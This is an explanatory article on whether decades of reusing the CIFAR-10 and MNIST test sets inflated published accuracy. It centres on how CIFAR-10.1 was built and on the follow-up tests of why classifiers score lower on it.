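# Fresh test sets for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and what they show about decades of benchmark reuse

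## The two benchmarks and the problem of reusing a test set

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are public collections of small labelled images. Machine-learning researchers use them to compare classifiers, programs that assign each image one label from a fixed list. Researchers fit a classifier to the images in a collection's training set, then run it on a separate test set of 10,000 images and count how many it labels correctly. They report the percentage correct as an estimate of how often the classifier would be right on new images of the same kind.

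Researchers call such a collection a benchmark. The MNIST test digits have been public since 1998 and the CIFAR-10 test photographs since 2009. Over those years, many people have kept the ideas that raised the score on these images and dropped the rest. This could have made the published scores too high. Checking requires images that played no part in that selection, and a few groups have produced them.

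### The images and their history

MNIST consists of greyscale images of single handwritten digits, 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges built it from handwriting collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had meant the digits of Census Bureau employees for training and those of high-school students for testing. The students' digits were much harder to read, so a poor test score could reflect the change of writers as much as any weakness in the learning method. LeCun, Cortes and Burges therefore mixed both groups into the training set and the test set, and made sure that no writer appeared in both sets (*The MNIST Database*). *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), a study of MNIST's origins, reports that they had the dataset ready in 1994 and released it in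 1998.

The MNIST web page also carried a public table of results, which gives a fair picture of how people used the test set. A plain linear classifier from 1998 had an error rate of 12.0%, or 1,200 misread digits. A 2012 committee of 35 convolutional networks (neural networks that apply the same small filters across the whole image) had an error rate of 0.23%, or 23 misread digits. The table lists dozens of other methods between these two, all scored on the same 10,000 digits.

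CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images from each class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made the collection at the University of Toronto. They took the photographs from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million thumbnails. Another group had gathered these by typing English nouns into search engines, which made the labels unreliable. *How Small is Big Enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2024) traces the cleanup to a summer school in August 2008, where students sorted images by hand. The name comes from the school's sponsor, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

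Part of CIFAR-10's appeal was practical. One person interviewed by Souza and colleagues remarked that any student could run it on a laptop, and the set was still large enough to train a neural network properly. It became the most used dataset in the machine-learning literature indexed by Papers With Code, a site that linked papers to their code and results. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the site counted more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 scores, a count that excludes the unpublished runs behind each paper. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) explain their choice of CIFAR-10 by noting that it was the second most common dataset, after MNIST, at NIPS 2017, one of the field's main conferences.

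### What a test score estimates

The standard theory assumes that the test images and all future images come from the same probability distribution over labelled images, usually written D. A classifier's true error rate is the probability that it mislabels a new image drawn from D. Its test error is the fraction of images it mislabels in a finite test set. If the test images are drawn independently from D and nobody used them in choosing the classifier, each one is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the true error rate. With many test images, the test error is therefore close to the true error rate.

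How close depends on the number of images. For an observed error rate e on n images, the usual 95% confidence interval is

e ± 2 × √( e × (1 − e) / n ).

Yadav and Bottou calculate that a 1% error rate on MNIST's 10,000 test images has an uncertainty of ±0.2 percentage points, which is 100 misread digits give or take 20. By the same formula, a 5% error rate on CIFAR-10 has an uncertainty of about ±0.4 points. Many of the improvements in the MNIST table are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so even a modest bias would be as large as the improvements researchers were reporting.

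The formula is valid only if the test set is used once, a condition that Yadav and Bottou state and that almost no one meets. Suppose a researcher tries 100 versions of a digit classifier, each with a true error rate of exactly 1%. On 10,000 test digits, their measured error rates will vary around 1% by chance, typically by 0.1 percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will show an error rate of roughly 0.75%. The researcher reports that version, but its error rate on new digits would be about 1%.

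In this example, the test labels influenced the result only through the choice of which version to keep, since nobody trained on a test image. That choice still invalidated the coin-toss argument, because the reported classifier was no longer independent of the images used to score it. This is called adaptive overfitting, where a test score is too high because someone used the same test set to choose the model. In real tuning, the versions also differ in quality, so the top score reflects both some true improvement and some luck, and readers can't tell from the published number how much of each. Versions of one design also tend to fail on the same images, so picking the best one inflates the score less than in the example.

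Most of these choices concern hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training starts, such as the number of layers in a network or the size of the steps by which it learns. The standard precaution is to tune them on a validation set, a portion of the training images held back for the purpose, and to use the test set only once, at the end. But this protects only against a researcher's own tuning, and Recht and colleagues point out that researchers also build on each other's work. If someone starts from a published network design that others noticed because it did well on the public test set, careful validation afterwards does not undo that selection. Methods that fail to beat the previous best are also less likely to be published, which adds to the selection.

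A 1973 textbook, quoted by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in their textbook chapter *Datasets*, already described a long series of refinements guided by repeated testing as "training on the testing data", and observed that the mistake tends to go unnoticed until new samples arrive. A later textbook recommends keeping the test set in a vault. *Datasets* also reports that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, by Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), lists widely copied programs that still tune and report on the same labels, including the official ImageNet example from PyTorch, a standard software library. ImageNet is a larger photographic benchmark with 1,000 classes. Its official test labels are often withheld, so researchers report on its validation images instead. The PyTorch example scores the network on those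 images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that did best.

So the condition behind the confidence interval fails for both benchmarks. In the theoretical worst case, the error of the estimate grows quickly as the rounds of feedback accumulate, but that case may not describe what researchers do in practice.

### Three sources of a lower score

The obvious way to check for overfitting is to collect new images, run the old classifiers on them and compare the results. If a classifier was right on 95% of the original test images and is right on 88% of the new ones, its accuracy has dropped by seven percentage points. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) shows why such a drop is not necessarily the amount of overfitting.

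Write S for the original test set and D for the distribution it came from, S′ for the new test set and D′ for the distribution that the new images came from. Write L(·) for the error rate of one fixed classifier on any of these. The difference between the old and the new test error then splits exactly into three terms:

L(S) − L(S′) = ( L(S) − L(D) ) + ( L(D) − L(D′) ) + ( L(D′) − L(S′) ).

The term L(S) − L(D) is the adaptivity gap, the difference between the error rate on the reused test set S and the true error rate on D, the distribution S came from. If the classifier were chosen without using S, the gap would be due only to chance. Using S to choose the classifier biases the test error downward.

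The middle term, L(D) − L(D′), is the distribution gap. It compares two true error rates, so random sampling does not affect it. It is nonzero whenever the process that produced the new images tends to yield slightly easier or harder ones than the original process did, for instance because the people sorting the photographs were more willing to accept blurred ones.

The remaining term, L(D′) − L(S′), is sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of images for the new test set. The coin-toss argument fully applies to it because the classifier was fixed before anyone ran it on S′.

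All three terms are gaps in error, so a harder new set makes the left-hand side negative. Every sign flips if the terms are written as accuracies instead. The drop in accuracy is the sum of the three accuracy gaps, and inflated old scores and harder new images both increase it.

Sampling error is the easiest term to account for because its size is known in advance. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 new images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval at most two. Sampling error therefore cannot explain a drop of seven points.

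The other two terms are hard to separate. Take the classifier that fell from 95% to 88%, and ignore sampling error. If its true accuracy on D is 88%, reuse of the old test set had inflated its score by seven points, and the new images are exactly as hard as the old ones. If its true accuracy on D is 95%, reuse had not inflated the score, and the new images are harder. Any figure in between fits equally well. The experiment measures accuracy on S and S′, but separating the two terms requires the accuracy on D, which nobody observes. Testing the same classifier on more images from D′ would make the 88% more precise but would not separate them.

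### What each explanation predicts for many models

Recht and colleagues tested many classifiers, published over about a decade, and looked at how the drop in accuracy changes from one to the next. This approach assumes that later models have gone through more adaptive overfitting than early ones, because they come at the end of a longer series of choices guided by the same test set. The assumption seems natural, but it is a claim about how a research community behaves rather than a theorem.

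If it holds, and if adaptive overfitting is behind the drops, then the newest and highest-scoring models should lose the most. For example, three models from successive periods with original accuracies of 90%, 94% and 97% might score 89%, 91% and 91.5% on fresh images. A gain of 7 points on the original test set would then be a gain of only 2.5 points on the new one. On a plot of new accuracy against old, the points would rise less and less steeply, a pattern usually called diminishing returns. In the extreme case they would level off, meaning that researchers were still improving on the 10,000 test images but no longer on any others.

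If the new images are harder, every model should lose accuracy on them, including the old ones. Reuse of the test set can have done little to inflate the score of a method that predates most of the tuning, so a large drop for such a method is hard to attribute to reuse. If each of the three imaginary models lost six points on the new images, they would score 84%, 88% and 91%, and the gains from one model to the next would be unchanged. The loss may differ across models, since some may handle hard images better than others, but harder images alone give no reason to expect it to grow with each year of tuning.

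Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can miss some overfitting. Any tuning on a test set might, from early on, reduce every model's accuracy on new data by roughly the same amount. All models would then drop together, just as they would on a harder test set. The distribution gap and the adaptivity gap could also offset each other. If better models lose less accuracy on hard images, their distribution gap would shrink as their adaptivity gap grew, and a plot of the total drops would show only the net effect. Comparing many models can therefore rule out strong, growing overfitting much more convincingly than it can rule out overfitting of every kind.

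### Two ways to obtain fresh images

How much of this ambiguity remains depends on where the fresh images come from. One option is to return to the source of the original images and select new ones by the original rules. Recht and colleagues built the new test set CIFAR-10.1 this way, which was possible because CIFAR-10 had left most of Tiny Images unused. The procedure works for any benchmark with a surviving source and decent documentation, and it also shows whether a published accuracy holds up when somebody else repeats the work. But people have to decide again which images are clear enough to include, and no written instruction settles every case. D′ may closely resemble D but still differ from it, so the distribution gap stays in the equation with an unknown value.

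The cleaner way to test for adaptive overfitting is to recover examples that the benchmark's makers set aside when they built it. Ideally they would have collected twice as many images as they needed, split them at random and left one half unused for some years. Both halves would then come from the same distribution, so the middle term would be zero, and any drop too large to be sampling error would have to be adaptive overfitting, including the constant kind. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

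MNIST has something close to an unused test set from the same distribution as the original. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou suggest this may have been because the full set was annoyingly slow to handle on the computers of the time. The other 50,000 were later lost, until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from the NIST originals as part of the QMNIST dataset. No one could have tuned a classifier on those digits in the meantime. They control for distribution shift much better than a newly selected test set can, though how well depends on how faithful the reconstruction is and how the makers chose the 10,000 digits they released.

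## CIFAR-10.1, new images from the original source

CIFAR-10.1, which Recht and colleagues released in 2018, contains about 2,000 photographs from Tiny Images. They tried to choose the photographs the same way CIFAR-10's images were chosen.

### How CIFAR-10 came out of Tiny Images

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, wanted to know whether a computer could recognise objects just by looking up the most similar pictures in a very large collection. To build the collection, they took every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database of how English words relate in meaning, and submitted each one to seven image search engines. They downloaded images for about eight months, keeping at most 3,000 per noun. After removing blank images and copies under the same noun, they had 79,302,017 images for 75,062 nouns. Their hardware could not hold that many at full size, so they shrank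 each one to 32 by 32 pixels. In one test, volunteers could still sort colour images of this size into 15 types of scene with more than 80% accuracy.

Each image in Tiny Images is labeled only with its keyword, the noun whose search returned it. To measure the labels' accuracy, Torralba and colleagues checked 3,526 images by hand. Accuracy dropped after about the hundredth result of a search, then settled at around 44%. It was higher for narrow nouns than for broad ones.

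*Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how the Toronto group turned part of this material into a usable benchmark. They wanted 6,000 good photographs for each of ten classes, more than any single keyword could supply. Each student labeller was assigned one class and looked through all the images under its name and its WordNet hyponyms, which are words for narrower kinds of the same thing. For "ship", these include "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate". Because every image already had a rough label, the students only had to remove the mislabelled ones. The group paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush, and the researchers then checked every label.

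The students worked from an instruction sheet. Its main test was whether they would be "quite likely" to give the class name if asked for a single basic category for the main object. They were to reject line drawings and pictures in which two objects were about equally prominent, but keep images of objects that were seen from odd angles, partly hidden or set against cluttered backgrounds. In doubtful cases, they were to treat wrongly including an image as worse than wrongly leaving one out. Even with these rules, strict and generous labellers could apply the "quite likely" test differently.

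After the labelling, the researchers removed duplicates, which they identified by the L2 distance between images. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two images' numbers. Krizhevsky set the distance threshold for duplicates loosely enough to catch copies re-saved as JPEGs, which changes the pixel values slightly. The researchers then split each class at random into training and test images.

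### Repeating the selection

Each CIFAR-10 class is therefore a mixture of images from many narrow searches, and a new test set with a different mixture could be harder or easier for that reason alone. Trucks found under "fire truck", for instance, are mostly red, while those found under "dump truck" are not. So Recht and colleagues began by working out which keyword each CIFAR-10 image had come from. This was easy, because every one of them has an exact copy in Tiny Images, at an L2 distance of zero. (The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020, but in 2018 it was still available.)

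Some classes have an odd mix of keywords. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and "stealth fighter" is third. According to the shares that Recht and colleagues list, more than one in six airplanes came from these two searches. The most common keyword for birds is "cassowary", just ahead of "bird". A few of the cats came from a search for "nougat". Anyone collecting new airplane and bird pictures without this list would have ended up with many more airliners and sparrows.

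Recht and colleagues kept the 25 most common keywords for each class, and these 250 keywords account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out the rest because classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 may not have learned to recognize such rare kinds of image, and including them might have made the new test set unintentionally harder.

Two of the researchers then divided the selection between them as the students and researchers in Toronto had done. One took the students' role. For each keyword, this person looked at the images already in CIFAR-10, then followed the original instruction sheet to pick suitable new ones from those left over in Tiny Images, producing about 9,000 candidates in total. The other took the Toronto researchers' role and went through all the candidates, removing any that seemed unclear or broke the rules. Recht and colleagues admit that some of these criteria are subjective.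 When a few keywords ran short, the first person went back for more. "Alley cat", which makes up less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10, was the only keyword that required examining every available image.

Looking at the existing images first gave the new labeller a useful idea of what the students had accepted, but it could not fully reproduce their judgement. CIFAR-10 does not include the images the students only just rejected, so it does not show the limit of what they would accept.

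Recht and colleagues drew a random sample from the remaining images in which each keyword had nearly the same share as in CIFAR-10. "Tabby cat" accounts for 1.78% of both sets, and no listed keyword differs by more than about 0.05 percentage points, or one image in a set of this size.

They then looked for near-duplicates, pairs of images that show the same object in the same pose and differ only in zoom, colour, stretch or a small displacement. A near-duplicate of a training image would be a weak test. For every new image, they inspected by eye its ten nearest neighbours in the CIFAR-10 training and test sets, once by L2 distance and once by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. They also removed near-duplicates within the new set. Each time they removed images, they drew replacements with the same keywords and checked again, until they found no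 more near-duplicates. This check was stricter than the original one, and they later tested whether the difference could explain the lower scores.

Recht and colleagues ran no classifier on the new images until they had finished collecting them. If they had seen scores earlier, they might have been tempted to adjust the selection until the results looked reasonable, and the new test set would no longer have been independent of the models. They also printed random samples from the old and new sets side by side, revealing which was which only in a footnote, so that readers could judge for themselves how similar the two sets were.

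### Why about 2,000 images, and two releases

Tiny Images could have supplied more than 2,000 new test images, but Recht and colleagues give two reasons for stopping there. The first is that 2,000 images were enough for their purpose. If a classifier labels 90% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. That is narrow enough to detect the drops they had decided would be interesting, which were those well above one percentage point.

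They also kept the test set small because some keywords had only a limited supply of suitable photographs, and a larger set would have forced them to accept more doubtful ones. In 2019, Recht and colleagues added that CIFAR-10 might have left mostly "harder" images behind in the source. This worry is reasonable because, by Krizhevsky's account, the students who did the labelling were told to examine every image under a keyword, so some of the leftovers may be images they had already rejected. A small new set reduces this bias, since it can use the best of the remaining images, but doesn't remove it. If the students had already taken the clearest photographs, even a careful second selection from the same pool would be slightly harder.

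CIFAR-10.1 has two releases, v4 and v6, which differ only slightly. v4 has 2,021 images. According to the release notes in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, it was the first version on which Recht and colleagues tested any classifier, and the main results all come from it. Its one known flaw is a shortage of ships, which make up 8% of the images instead of 10%. Ships are spread over more rare keywords than the other classes, so v4's limit of 25 keywords excluded more of them. For v6, Recht and colleagues used the 50 most common keywords of each class and rounded the numbers so that every class had exactly 200 images, for a total of 2,000.

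The missing ships made little difference to the scores. On v6, the weaker models gained about 0.3 points, and the best model's accuracy didn't change.

### What the classifiers scored

Recht and colleagues tested 30 classifiers in 2018, and the 2019 paper covers 34. For the neural networks, they used other people's published code, downloading trained models where these existed and otherwise running the published training commands. They wrote their own code only for the older methods. The table shows five of the 34, with the most recent method at the top and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

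| Classifier | Original test set (%) | CIFAR-10.1 v4 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 [98.1, 98.6] | 95.5 [94.5, 96.4] | 2.9 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 [96.8, 97.4] | 93.0 [91.8, 94.1] | 4.1 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0 [92.5, 93.5] | 84.9 [83.2, 86.4] | 8.1 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 [87.9, 89.2] | 77.5 [75.7, 79.3] | 11.0 |
| Random features | 85.6 [84.9, 86.3] | 73.1 [71.1, 75.1] | 12.5 |

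The random-features method compares an image with 256,000 small patches cut from other images and trains only the final step, which turns the results into a label. Cuda-convnet is a version of AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning popular in image recognition in 2012. VGG, from 2014, is a deeper convolutional network. Shake-Shake, from 2017, randomly mixes parallel branches of the network during training, and Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. AutoAugment, from 2018, automatically searches for useful ways to distort the training images, and is used here with PyramidNet, whose layers gradually grow wider.

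All 34 models did worse on the new images. AutoAugment PyramidNet had the smallest drop, 2.9 points, and a smaller random-features model had the largest, 15.4 points. The confidence intervals for the new scores extend about two points either way at most, so sampling error cannot explain the drops. The drops were also not specific to one software library, since two VGG networks from different sources, written for different libraries, lost 8.1 and 8.3 points.

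These drops are large for this benchmark. The VGG network scored slightly lower on the new images than random features, a method from 2011, did on the old ones.

But the order of the models hardly changed. Of the 34, 13 kept the same rank, including the top four and the bottom five. A network called DARC moved the most, falling from 12th to 16th. Most of the movement was among models whose original scores had been very close. Those ranked 6th to 10th, for example, had all been within about 0.2 points of each other, and a test set of 2,021 images is too small to rank such close models reliably. Someone who had used the old test set to choose between two models with clearly different scores would almost always have chosen the one that was also better on the new images.

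### The fitted line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its original accuracy, the points lay close to a straight line. With both accuracies in per cent, the line is

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7.

To see how much the slope depended on chance, they refitted the line to 100,000 random resamplings of the data, which gave a 95% interval of 1.63 to 1.76 for the slope and −78.6 to −67.5 for the constant. The 30 models of 2018 had given a similar line, with a slope of 1.62. They also tested a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. It fell almost exactly on the line, so this kind of robustness did not help with the new photographs.

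A slope of 1.69 means that each additional point on the original test set went with about 1.7 additional points on the new one. Shake-Shake with Cutout, for instance, beat VGG by 4.1 points on the old images and by 8.1 on the new. The slope is also steep among the top models, even though adaptive overfitting should show up most in the latest and best ones. In the full results, twenty models scored at least 95% on the original test set. From the lowest of these to the highest, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on the old images and by 7.0 on the new.

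Some techniques did not follow the line. Adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised its original score by only 0.12 points but its score on the new images by about 1.5 points, where the line would have predicted 0.2. On a test set this small, 1.5 points is about 30 photographs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Adding Cutout to a wide ResNet raised its score by about 1 point on the old images and 2.2 on the new. Recht and colleagues also noticed that making a ResNet wider helped more on the new images than making it deeper. In these cases, the old test set understated the value of an improvement, whereas the concern about years of reuse is that it leads test sets to overstate improvements.

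The picture is less flattering to the newer models if one counts errors instead of correct answers. Subtracting both accuracies from 100 turns the same line into

new error = 1.69 × original error + 3.7.

A model that makes many errors on the old images makes a little under twice as many on the new ones. For a model that makes very few, the constant 3.7 matters more, and its errors can nearly triple. Recht and colleagues list the ratio of new errors to old: 1.7 for a plain AlexNet, 2.2 for the VGG network in the table, and about 3 for several of the stronger models. VGG made more than four times as many errors as AutoAugment PyramidNet on the original test set and about three and a half times as many on the new one. So the newer model's lead grew in percentage points but shrank as a ratio of errors.

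Both ways of counting are valid, and the shrinking ratio isn't in itself evidence of adaptive overfitting. If a few per cent of the new photographs are so hard that nearly every model gets them wrong, all models will make a similar number of extra errors, and the models that made the fewest errors before will have the largest proportional increase. Which models "lost more" therefore depends on the scale. Recht and colleagues report a closer fit on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 100%.

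Under the linear fit, even a perfect score on the original test set would correspond to only 96.3% on the new one. AutoAugment PyramidNet had already reached 95.5% on the new set in 2018, about two points above the fit's prediction for it. A straight line in raw percentages therefore summarizes the models tested in 2018 and 2019 well, but it is a poor guide to much stronger ones.

More recent results do little to extend the line. Fregonara and colleagues trained several kinds of network in 2026, choosing their settings on validation images. These networks averaged 86.2% on CIFAR-10.1. On the line, that corresponds to about 94% on the original test set, roughly the accuracy of a 2015 ResNet, so the results provide no evidence about the most accurate models. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tests a classifier on all 2,021 images of v4, but it reports certified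 robustness, the share of images on which the classifier is guaranteed to keep the correct label under any change up to a given size. Such figures are much lower than plain accuracies and cannot be compared with the line.

### No diminishing returns, and what could still be hidden

Recht and colleagues found that the line had a slope above 1 and that the points did not level off towards the right of the plot. Strong adaptive overfitting would have produced a slope below 1 or a levelling off. They conclude that reusing the test set did not lead to diminishing returns, and that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the drops. They think the main cause is a distribution gap, with the new photographs slightly harder than the old ones despite the effort to match them.

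The results for the oldest methods support this reading. Random features date from the benchmark's early years and left much less to tune than a modern network, yet they lost more accuracy than any of the deep networks. Test-set reuse could explain this only if it had inflated the random-features score by 12 points or more and the score of a 2018 network by at most three.

CIFAR-10 was also a good place to look for the effect, because it has probably gone through more tuning than ImageNet, where each experiment takes far more compute. The 2019 paper also includes a new test set for ImageNet, and the slope there was above 1 too, at 1.11. If heavier tuning flattened the line, we would expect CIFAR-10 to have the lower slope, but the benchmarks differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

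Recht and colleagues say their experiment rules out "the most dangerous form of adaptive overfitting", but they concede that it cannot rule out a form that inflates all the original scores about equally. Suppose every model's original score was two percentage points above its true accuracy on the old distribution. Correcting the scores would move every model two points to the left on the plot. The line would still have a slope of 1.69 and the models would stay in the same order, so the plot would not reveal the inflation.

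The scores put a rough limit on such a constant gap. If the new photographs are at least as hard as the old ones, a model's score cannot have been inflated by more than it dropped, apart from sampling error. AutoAugment PyramidNet dropped by 2.9 points, with an uncertainty of about one point, so an inflation shared equally by all the models can be no larger than about three or four points. VGG dropped by 8.1 points and random features by 12.5, so at least half of VGG's drop and more than two thirds of the drop for random features must have some other cause.

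## Tests of why scores fall on CIFAR-10.1

The scores of the 34 models don't rule out a constant inflation of up to three or four points. Recht and colleagues ran follow-up experiments to find out whether overfitting or something else had lowered the scores on the new images. Several used few images, so a result of "no difference" means little unless we know how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

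### Cross-validation on the original images

The most direct check on adaptive overfitting uses only the original CIFAR-10 images. Krizhevsky had split each class at random into training and test images, so the 50,000 training images come from the same distribution as the 10,000 official test images. Recht and colleagues randomly divided the training images into five folds with equal numbers of every class. They held out one fold and combined the other four with the official test images to make a training set of the usual 50,000 images. They then retrained a network on this set and scored it on the held-out fold. They repeated this for each fold with three networks.

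| Network | Official test set (%) | Range over five folds (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.6 | 93.5 to 94.0 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7 | 96.0 to 96.5 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 97.2 to 97.4 | 93.0 |

Researchers adopted these designs partly because they did well on the 10,000 official test images. If part of that success came from peculiarities of those images, it would not carry over to a different 10,000, and the fold scores would be lower than the official ones. There is no distribution gap here that could also affect the scores. But 14 of the 15 fold scores were higher than the official score of the same network, and the other was only 0.1 points lower.

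The check is also fairly precise, because the five folds together contain 50,000 images. VGG averages 93.8% over the folds, 0.2 points above its official score, with a sampling error of about half a point. An inflation of much more than 0.3 points would therefore be hard to reconcile with VGG's result, and the results for the other two networks allow even less. That limit is far below three or four points, though it should be slightly looser because training the same design twice gives slightly different scores. VGG's official score was 93.0% in the main results and 93.6% here. Compared with the lower score, its fold average would be 0.8 points higher instead of 0.2.

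The check covers only three networks and leaves out the AutoAugment models, which had the highest scores. Some images in the folds may have helped to select these designs, since validation sets come from the training images. The check also cannot detect an advantage that the folds share with the official test set, such as test images that closely resemble training images. Because the original split was random, each fold should have about as many of these images as the official test set does.

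### Near-duplicates in the official test set

While removing near-duplicates from their own test set, Recht and colleagues noticed that about 800 of the official test images, or 8%, show the same object in the same pose as some training image. Most classifiers label 99% to 100% of these correctly, probably because networks usually learn their training images perfectly. CIFAR-10.1 contains no such images, so some drop in accuracy was to be expected.

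Its size follows from a short calculation. Take a network with an official accuracy of 93%, assume that it labels every near-duplicate correctly, and write a for its accuracy on the other 92% of the test images. Then

0.93 = 0.92 × a + 0.08 × 1.00,

which gives a ≈ 0.924. Without the near-duplicates the network would score about 92.4%, a loss of 0.6 points, whereas VGG and ResNet networks of this accuracy lost about eight. The effect is even smaller for better networks, since one that is right on 98% of all the images has little more to gain from the easy ones. No larger sample is needed to settle the point, because the calculation already assumes the greatest possible advantage.

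Barz and Denzler, in *Do we train on test data?*, counted fewer duplicates: 286 test images with a counterpart in the training set and 39 with one elsewhere in the test set, 3.25% in total. They used a small network to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then went through the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row that showed different things. Recht and colleagues had checked ten neighbours of every image under each of two similarity measures, which probably explains much of their higher count. Barz and Denzler created ciFAIR-10 by replacing the duplicates they found with new photographs from Tiny Images. On this test set, the error rates of six networks were 0.41 percentage points higher on average. Only Wide ResNet and DenseNet changed places in the ranking, and their original error rates had differed by a single image.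 The small rise in error is consistent with the calculation that near-duplicates account for only a small part of the drop on CIFAR-10.1.

### Retuning, extra training images and class balance

Another possibility is that researchers had fitted the networks' settings too closely to the old test images, so that other settings would do better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues searched for such settings with a 16-layer VGG network. They tried a grid of seven learning rates (the size of the steps in training), five amounts of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and five of weight decay (which keeps the network's internal numbers small). They also made sure that the best value of each setting was not at the edge of its range, since a wider search might then have found a better one.

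The best combination raised accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%, which means about ten more photographs were classified correctly. Even this gain is probably an overestimate, because picking the best of many combinations by their scores on CIFAR-10.1 is itself a way of tuning on the test set. Recht and colleagues had found a similarly small improvement, about 0.6 points, in the 2018 version of the study. The network's accuracy had fallen 8.3 points between the old test set and the new one, so badly chosen values of these three settings cannot explain much of the drop. The experiment did not test the network's design, which researchers had also chosen with the help of the old test set.

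If the new images contained something the old training images lacked, training on some of them should help. Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 of the new images to the 50,000 training images, retrained the same VGG network and tested it on the other half of CIFAR-10.1. With two different random halves, accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% for a network retrained without the extra images. They concluded that either there was no large shift between the two sets or the network could not learn it.

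This experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of one point, because with about 1,000 test images the scores are uncertain by a little over two points either way. It might also have missed a large shift, because the extra images made up only 2% of the training data, about 100 per class. If the new set contains more objects in awkward poses, for example, that may be far too few to teach a network to recognise them. CIFAR-10.2 allows a stronger test because it has its own training set.

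The shortage of ships in the main release is easier to dismiss as an explanation. It changed the mix of classes by only two percentage points, so it cannot have changed a network's accuracy by more than two points, even if the network got every ship right and every image that replaced them wrong. VGG's accuracy dropped 7.9 points on the exactly balanced release, compared with 8.1 on the main one.

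### Can a network tell the old images from the new?

To see whether a network could detect any difference between the two sets, Recht and colleagues trained networks, called discriminators, to predict which set an image came from. They trained them on 1,600 images from each set and tested them on another 400 from each, balancing the classes so that the discriminators could not use the missing ships as a clue. Random guessing would be right half the time.

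Two ResNets trained from scratch reached 50.1% and 50.3% accuracy. Two that were first trained to classify CIFAR-10 images reached 52.9% and 53.1%. The 95% interval for the best of them runs from 49.6% to 56.6%, which is consistent with pure guessing but also with being right 56% of the time. The experiment could have revealed an obvious difference in colour or framing across most of the images, but not a subtle one.

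Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, did find a difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. They used a two-sample test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. In their version, a neural network learns a measure of how similar two images are. The test then compares the similarities within each set to those between the sets, and checks whether the result is more extreme than it would be if the images had been shuffled between the sets at random. They trained the measure on 1,000 images from each set and ran the test on about 1,000 others from each. The test reported a difference in 74% of runs, compared with the roughly 5% expected at their threshold if the distributions were identical.

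Liu and colleagues also tried a test based on a discriminator's accuracy, essentially the method of Recht and colleagues, and it detected the difference in only 45% of runs. So a discriminator that fails to beat guessing is weak evidence that the two sets are alike. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, point out that tests based on maximum mean discrepancy often require samples of equal size, which means discarding data and losing power. CIFAR-10.1 has only about a fifth as many images as the official test set, so an equal-sized comparison leaves most of the old images unused. Wei and colleagues worked out how to choose the similarity measure without that restriction.

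### How similar-looking sets can differ in difficulty

It may seem odd that a network can lose eight points on images that another network can barely tell from the old ones. But the two results are compatible, as the numbers for VGG show. VGG mislabels 7.0% of the old images and 15.1% of the new ones. Imagine a discriminator that knows exactly which images VGG gets wrong and classes every one of them as new and all the others as old. It would be right about 93.0% of the old images and 15.1% of the new ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be

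( 93.0 + 15.1 ) / 2 ≈ 54%.

This is a special case of a result from Liu and colleagues: the accuracy of such a discriminator exceeds 50% by half the difference between the share of old images and the share of new images that it classes as old. An eight-point difference therefore raises its accuracy to only 54%. Even this would be hard for a real discriminator to achieve, because it receives the images without their labels and cannot check which ones VGG got wrong.

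Both sets contain easy and hard images, and the new set may differ only in having more hard ones. A partly hidden dog in CIFAR-10.1 may look no different from one in the official test set. Recht and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that a mixture of easy and hard images could explain why the models' scores lie along a line.

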